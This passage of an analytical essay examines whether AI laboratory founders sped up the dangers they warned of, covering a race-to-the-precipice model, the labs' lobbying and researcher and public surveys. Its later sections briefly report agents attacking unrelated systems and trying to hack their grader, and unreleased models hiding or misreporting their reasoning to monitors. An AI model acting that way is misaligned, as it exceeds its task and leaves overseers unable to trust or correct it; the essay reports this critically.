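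An AI founder's interest is less clear. A warning might scare off customers or bring on regulation, but it also makes the product sound important, and investors don't seem to mind. Basu notes that in September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", a delay that may have had a real cost. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

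Some of the evidence fits the suspicion that founders want rules to keep out competitors. Licences like those Altman proposed usually favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. But he told the senators that small companies should not bear the same burden, and Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier. Hassabis's plan would still help the leading companies by giving them an early say in the tests and an official title that he expected to carry "significant prestige". The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap".

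The companies' lobbying is a better guide to their intentions than their founders' testimony. In June 2023, a month after Altman testified, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

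A company can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular law is bad. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was also consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. His own change of position is harder to explain. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI, although two years earlier he had proposed a licensing agency that would have had much the same power. He may have changed his mind because he feared that China would overtake the United States. Whatever his reason, his first testimony did not represent a settled OpenAI policy.

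Hassabis's record is less contradictory, partly because he speaks for himself while Google does the lobbying. Those who write for the DeepMind Institute also speak for themselves. This arrangement lets Legg and Hassabis speak more frankly, but a government that takes their advice can't assume Google will support it.

### Warnings from people who left

Some insiders have left their companies to speak more freely. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, after ten years there, and told the New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work. He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. At 75, with the field's highest prize, he had little to gain from exaggerating. His explanation also suggests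 that people who stay may hold something back.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. No founder had risked so large a share of his wealth to give a warning. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without fear of retaliation.

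Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, left OpenAI in early 2021. In his April 2023 essay *My views on "doom"*, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Few people understand how developers train these systems as well as he does. But he had left OpenAI two years earlier, so his time there tells us little about what he knew of its latest models.

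## Whether the new laboratories sped up what they feared

The main charge against the founders is that they brought dangerous AI closer. While warning the public and governments about AI, they hired leading researchers, bought computers and gave their rivals a reason to hurry. Several of them founded a new laboratory because they distrusted an existing one.

### Five laboratories

| Laboratory | Founders | Whom they distrusted | Stated reason for founding it |
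|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | No particular laboratory | To solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others | Google and DeepMind | To put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests |
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff | OpenAI | To show that a careful company can succeed, so that others copy it |
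| xAI (2023) | Musk and a team of researchers | OpenAI and Google | To build an AI that seeks the truth about the universe |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | OpenAI, by implication | To build safe superintelligence without commercial pressure |

Musk argued in April 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause, which he signed. Sutskever announced his company a month after leaving OpenAI. He said it would release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, so it would have no customers rushing it. But he also planned to advance AI's abilities as fast as he safely could.

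Amodei has explained his reasons most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts the best staff and its competitors copy it to win them back. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This account has some outside support. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. But Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

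The founders often had good reason for their distrust, but each new laboratory left the older ones running and had to raise large sums to keep up with them. That doesn't prove that every split sped up AI. Anthropic's founders would probably have built similar models if they had stayed at OpenAI. But by leaving, they gave investors a second company to fund and OpenAI a competitor that knew its methods.

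### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI was founded, models mathematically what might happen when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

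The number μ is how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by giving up a little safety.

The model also includes enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε faces a trade-off:

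- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
- If it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams start at complete safety, with μ and e both equal to 1, a team that gives up 0.01 of safety gains 0.01 from its better chance of winning and loses only 0.005 from the added danger. It therefore cuts safety, and its rival does the same. They stop when safety (s) reaches 0.5, because the gain has then fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. The chance of disaster at that point is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to care how dangerous its own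 AI would be. A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
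| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it if capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins and each team knows only its own capability. A weak team willing to take big risks is then less likely to win.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. When e is 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

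Some of these assumptions fit the real laboratories well. The laboratories publish test scores and hire one another's staff, so they know roughly where their rivals stand. There is also plenty of enmity between them. At a summit in India in February 2026, most of the business leaders on stage held hands and raised them, but Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, each held up a fist instead, according to the Chinese site 新浪网's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026).

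The model's assumption of a single winner fits less well, since several companies have had similar systems for years and a company that falls behind can catch up. That assumption could become more realistic if AI takes over AI research and a small lead grows quickly. Safety work also doesn't always slow companies down. Learning from human preferences, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and easier to sell. Finally, teams in the model know exactly how much danger they are accepting, whereas Legg could not say whether the risk was 5% or 50%.

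The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model is useful for showing why good intentions may not be enough. Every team in it wants to avoid a disaster, yet adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely. To justify starting another laboratory, its founders have to show that it will make the others more careful or less hostile, which is what Amodei claims for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

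OpenAI's leaders recognised this problem early. In the charter they published in April 2018, they said they were concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They promised that if a project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

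If OpenAI kept this promise, one fewer team would be competing at the most dangerous moment, and the leader could spend its time on safety instead of on staying ahead. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. The promise also covers only a project that gets close "before we do", so it would never bind a company that always believed it was tied or ahead. The charter also said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gave it a reason to make sure no rival got there first.

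There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, still cited the clause as a protection against racing. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival that November, when the directors who had dismissed Altman asked Amodei to replace him and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both offers, according to 新浪网. The directors urgently needed a new chief executive, and nothing suggests that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

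*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out a new list of commitments that omits the promise. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is weaker than the promise, because a company can collaborate on safety and still compete on everything else. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company has formally withdrawn the promise.

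The clause in OpenAI's charter would have mattered most in 2026, when Anthropic was beating OpenAI in the market and leaders of both companies thought that very powerful AI was near. OpenAI could argue that it was just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic was no safer. The charter gives nobody outside OpenAI a way to challenge either argument.

### ChatGPT and "wartime"

Until late 2022, several companies had chatbots they chose not to release. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and a working version of its model, Claude. In *Anthropic*, Singh describes a staff debate in which some feared that a successful release would make other laboratories rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei held Claude back and, according to NDTV, has since said he wanted to avoid starting an arms race.

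OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, the company hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, and its mere existence helped to start the race.

Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In March, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public and Anthropic launched Claude. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April. About five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn. Mallaby concludes that AI companies lost their incentives to move gradually once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

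The remark is striking because Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers into one careful team. It is good evidence that he felt he had to move faster, but it doesn't show that DeepMind skipped any particular test. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting its next model, GPT-4, before releasing it in March 2023, and the chatbots of that time were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The greater harm to caution was that Google and Anthropic now had to worry about customers and investors when deciding when to release their models.

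### How much sooner AI arrived

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AGI had begun to cooperate, and Musk turned the discussion into a quarrel about who would own AGI.

There was some cooperation to lose, but Yudkowsky probably overstates how much. Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed when Musk and Hoffman backed a competitor after attending his oversight board. But the board's only meeting had achieved nothing, and Facebook was already building its own AI laboratory. The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI also later worked together.

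Critics make a similar case against Anthropic. Some effective altruists say its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, but that it later released models it described as the most capable available. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) traces the race for ever more powerful models back to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

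The evidence that OpenAI sped up AI is strongest for the years around 2019 and 2020. OpenAI bet on training ever larger language models, while DeepMind, according to Mallaby, looked down on this as brute-force engineering and fell behind. DeepMind had perhaps the best researchers in the world, and without OpenAI they would have been working on something else.

Defenders of the builders reply that others would soon have done the same. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these models, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot. Meta and several Asian companies trained models about the size of GPT-3 within two years of its release, though they had OpenAI's example to follow. Computing also kept getting cheaper, so a project that only OpenAI would pay for in 2020 would have been affordable for many more companies a few years later.

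A rough calculation shows how much sooner a company can train a model by spending more. If better chips and methods cut the cost of training a given model by two-thirds each year, the model costs a ninth as much after two years, so a company willing to spend ten times more than anyone else can train it about two years early. If costs only halve each year, the company gains a little over three years. The laboratories also produced some of the better methods, so costs would have fallen more slowly without the laboratories.

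Nobody can measure what would have happened without the new laboratories, but it seems plausible that they brought capable public chatbots, and the investment that followed, forward by one to three years. A decade is hard to believe because Google already had the people, the computers and most of the ideas. But Google was in no hurry to release what it had, so it is also hard to believe that the laboratories sped up nothing.

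The harm from losing a few years depends on when they are lost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, alignment researchers lost little when the early models arrived sooner, though governments could have used those years to prepare. But he also thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical level could greatly reduce the risk, so losing that time would be serious. The surge of investment after ChatGPT probably shortened the time between models that are useful to study and models that are dangerous.

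Some AI developers argue that starting early is safer because it leaves less of the spare hardware that Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about in 2010. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but a weaker one for buying chips as fast as possible. Altman writes that OpenAI is buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and these purchases speed up AI at every stage.

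### The pressure in late 2026

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were themselves saying that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei called for slower progress in AI's abilities, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with countries such as China. Altman supported him, and said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, rather than business pressure, should set the pace.

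Cooperation has been difficult in practice. OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an earlier plan for the two companies to test each other's models fell through after reaching the contract stage. Competition law is another obstacle. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally agreeing to slow down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

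In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, The Information reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He seemed to prefer an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Another proposal was to merge the main laboratories, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. He rejected the third, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. But he also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model face the same problem, since each would be better off if they all slowed down but loses by slowing down alone.

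Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely keep building more powerful models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

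These sources are anonymous and may not be typical of staff at either company, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not end the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Outsiders would also find it harder to see how far each company had got.

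A company that slows down alone also stands to lose more money than before. In 2022 Amodei could hold back a chatbot that hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so a long delay could now cost its shareholders and staff a lot of money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

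## Builders compared with advocates outside the companies

The new laboratories may have brought dangerous AI closer, but they may also have done more than anyone else to make people take the danger seriously. Judging this requires comparing their influence with what advocates outside the companies achieved in the same years, and considering what would probably have happened without each group.

### The advocates' work from 2014

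Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, six months after Google bought DeepMind. He expanded his earlier argument that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and would resist attempts to change that goal. For readers who thought such machines were centuries away, he cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. The book became a bestseller. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman recommended it a few months before he proposed OpenAI. The book therefore most clearly influenced wealthy people who could start or fund a laboratory.

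Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was better placed to persuade researchers. He had written the field's standard textbook with Norvig, and he presented the danger as a consequence of something researchers already knew about optimisation. In 2014 he summed up the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. A self-driving car told only to minimise travel time would accelerate and brake as hard as it could, because its objective leaves out the passengers' comfort. If people care a great deal about a neglected variable, the result can be disastrous.

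Russell also worked on a remedy. In 2016 he, Anca Dragan and two colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that is unsure what a person wants. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average. If the robot waits, and the person switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average is 7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason. The remedy depends on the person's judgement, though. If the person chooses wrongly more than 30% of the time, the robot in this example does better by going ahead.

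In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico where Bostrom and other advocates met DeepMind's founders, Musk and leading academics, with no journalists present. The open letter on AI that DeepMind's founders signed that month came out of the conference. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun later became the best-known opponent of the idea that AI threatens human survival, so signing evidently did not require researchers to concede much. But the letter let them support work on safety without seeming eccentric.

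Musk's gift of $10 million followed within days, and was about 20 times what the Singularity Institute had been spending in a year. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the 37 that won the first grants shared about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre under Bostrom. Russell also won a grant, as did Selman and Dietterich, who had both sat on the sceptical panel of 2009. The grants gave academics who might have ignored an essay by Yudkowsky a practical reason to think about AI risk.

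The institute's letter of 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, was much bolder. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted time to set up oversight and develop protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Russell, but no laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

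### Researchers

Advocates outside the companies were the first to argue publicly to AI researchers that AI risk deserved concern. DeepMind's founders had raised the issue with job applicants since 2010, but DeepMind and OpenAI published little on safety before 2016.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a series of surveys that began that year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, she and her colleagues compare three rounds:

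| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Researchers who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, although researchers' forecasts hardly changed. Over the next year, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only 2 points. The mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If alarm at AI's progress had been the main reason researchers valued safety work, most of the increase in support should have come after ChatGPT.

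Only 167 people answered the question about safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but samples of that size rarely differ by 19 points through chance alone. The question's broad wording is a bigger limitation. It covered any work on reducing AI's potential risks, so some respondents may have been thinking of biased software. Grace and her colleagues also asked about Russell's more specific argument. Researchers rated the problem it describes as more important in 2022 than in 2016. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, though respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

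These results suggest that argument and research persuaded people before chatbots did, but they can't show how much outside advocates and the companies each contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, Russell was running a research centre at Berkeley while DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing experiments on the same problems.

Some evidence suggests that the arguments affect how concerned people are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because people who are already worried read more about it. But AI Impacts reports that researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else.

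A researcher who gives a 5% estimate may not worry much about it. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 4% the concentration of power, so at most about 11% chose a worry close to AI risk. About 11% named malicious use alone, and 9% named misinformation.

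Grace has criticised this survey because only about 4% of those invited gave usable answers, compared with 15% for hers. Who chooses to answer can greatly affect the results. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question about extinction, the average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 16.2% among Grace's researchers. The two researcher surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something that is already happening. Few researchers in 2024 put AI risk first, after ten years of effort by both groups.

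Opinion seems to have moved again since then. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

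In another recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This result is less useful than it looks because the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad financial crisis could cause that without threatening human survival.

The change may be clearer in Eric Horvitz's record. He co-chaired the 2009 panel and reported then that its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, among others.

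### Companies, with Meta as a comparison

DeepMind's founders were the first to get a large technology company to accept limits because of AGI, and no outside advocate had anything comparable to bargain with. Facebook (now Meta), where LeCun had run AI research since December 2013, is a rough example of how a leading laboratory acts without such founders.

LeCun argues that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that compete for status. He says that intelligence alone doesn't create this desire, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous". His point about status is a good answer to science fiction, but not to Bostrom or Russell, whose arguments don't require a system that wants to dominate anyone.

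Meta began releasing its Llama models for outsiders to run themselves in 2023, so it could not recall them if they proved dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised governments that it would publish a policy on catastrophic risks. It did so in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. A leading company without worried founders still adopted a safety policy, but later and under outside pressure. The policy that governments asked for was also modelled on what more worried companies had already written.

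This is some evidence that the builders had influence, since Google might have behaved more like Meta if it had never bought DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because Meta also had commercial reasons to give its models away, and its views did not develop in isolation. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In November of that year, LeCun announced he would leave Meta at the end of the year.

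In July 2026 Meta employees joined staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in signing a statement on slowing AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI and made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab, wrote on the statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI was advancing faster than society might be ready for.

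Musk's company xAI is a reason not to give founders' beliefs too much weight. Musk had worried about AI longer than almost any other laboratory head, yet in July 2025 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing safety tests.

DeepMind would probably have existed without the advocates, because Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his youth. But its founders might not have asked Google for an oversight board, or found people to hire for a safety team.

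### The public

Neither the builders nor the outside advocates can take much credit for the public's belief that AI might be catastrophic. Films had made the idea familiar long before, and ChatGPT made it seem more relevant. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would advance beyond human control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The poll came almost a year before AI insiders gave their most dramatic warnings.

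Those warnings began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger also said the risk from present models was low, the news site Common Dreams reported. Within days, several chief executives called for a slowdown, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* describes.

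In a poll taken soon afterwards, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a similar poll from the same period to mean that people were accepting what AI leaders told them. That may be partly true, but the 2025 figures suggest that most of those people already believed it. The polls' questions differ too much to measure any increase in worry.

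The insiders may have had more effect on what people want done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. In another poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Nobody seems to have asked these questions in the same words before September, so the warnings' effect on these views is uncertain.

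Without the builders, the public would have had no ChatGPT in 2022 and no insiders to listen to in 2026. The advocates may have had little effect on the polls, but they gave the insiders more to say. Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic.

### Governments

For years neither group had much effect on Washington. In October 2016, after Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico letter and the founding of OpenAI, a White House report on AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". The British government was more receptive, writing in its 2021 AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI not aligned with human aims. The strategy was published a year before ChatGPT, and Britain was home to both DeepMind and the advocates' institutes at Oxford and Cambridge.

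In the spring of 2023 the advocates acted slightly earlier than the founders. Within four weeks of the pause letter, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act said they shared some of its concerns and called for a world summit on AI. On 24 April, a month before the founders met Sunak in Downing Street, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. The taskforce, which later became the British safety institute, at first aimed partly to build up Britain's own AI industry, so the founders may still have helped to turn it towards testing for catastrophic risks. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to run it. He was an investor in AI companies who had recently called for a slower race to "God-like AI".

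The builders have since had more success because they ask for less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No government has adopted either plan, but voluntary tests, which companies offered, became policy in Britain and the United States.

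The two groups' requests have moved closer together, mostly because company staff have moved towards the advocates. Hassabis, who had not signed the pause letter, agreed with Amodei at Davos in January 2026 that slower development would be better, but both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

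If the builders had never existed, governments would have had fewer models to test and less cooperative companies to deal with, but they would also have had less need to hurry. Without the advocates, officials who became alarmed in 2023 would have found fewer detailed proposals and fewer independent experts to hire.

### How the two groups depended on each other

The builders and the advocates each helped to create the other, so it is artificial to treat them as rivals for credit. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

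The newsletter Smoking Robot, which reproduces the post, took it as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on AI companies, and Altman probably enjoyed crediting an opponent with something Yudkowsky regretted. But other evidence supports much of what Altman wrote. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped to connect the company with Thiel. Thiel and Altman later discussed DeepMind's progress, which contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Altman's word "critical" is harder to confirm, because in his 2015 emails to Musk he gave Google as the reason for a new laboratory.

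Builders also influenced advocates. Musk first became alarmed in 2012 because of something Hassabis told him. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* two years later, and in 2015 he funded the Future of Life Institute's grants. One of the smaller grants went to AI Impacts, the project behind the best-known surveys of researchers, so a future founder of OpenAI helped to fund that work. Musk might have become worried when he read *Superintelligence* even if Hassabis had not alarmed him first, but without Bostrom and the Puerto Rico conference he might have been worried and had no research programme to support.

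The two groups also shared staff and arguments. Rohin Shah, who helps to lead safety research at DeepMind, did his doctorate at Russell's centre, where Dragan also worked. Advocates now quote the builders as evidence that the danger is real. The treaty proposal cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, as well as warnings from Altman and Musk. A reader who doubts Yudkowsky may trust Amodei, but the builders' views are not entirely independent of the advocates' views. Amodei was discussing the Singularity Institute's arguments with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011.

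### Whether progress would have persuaded people anyway

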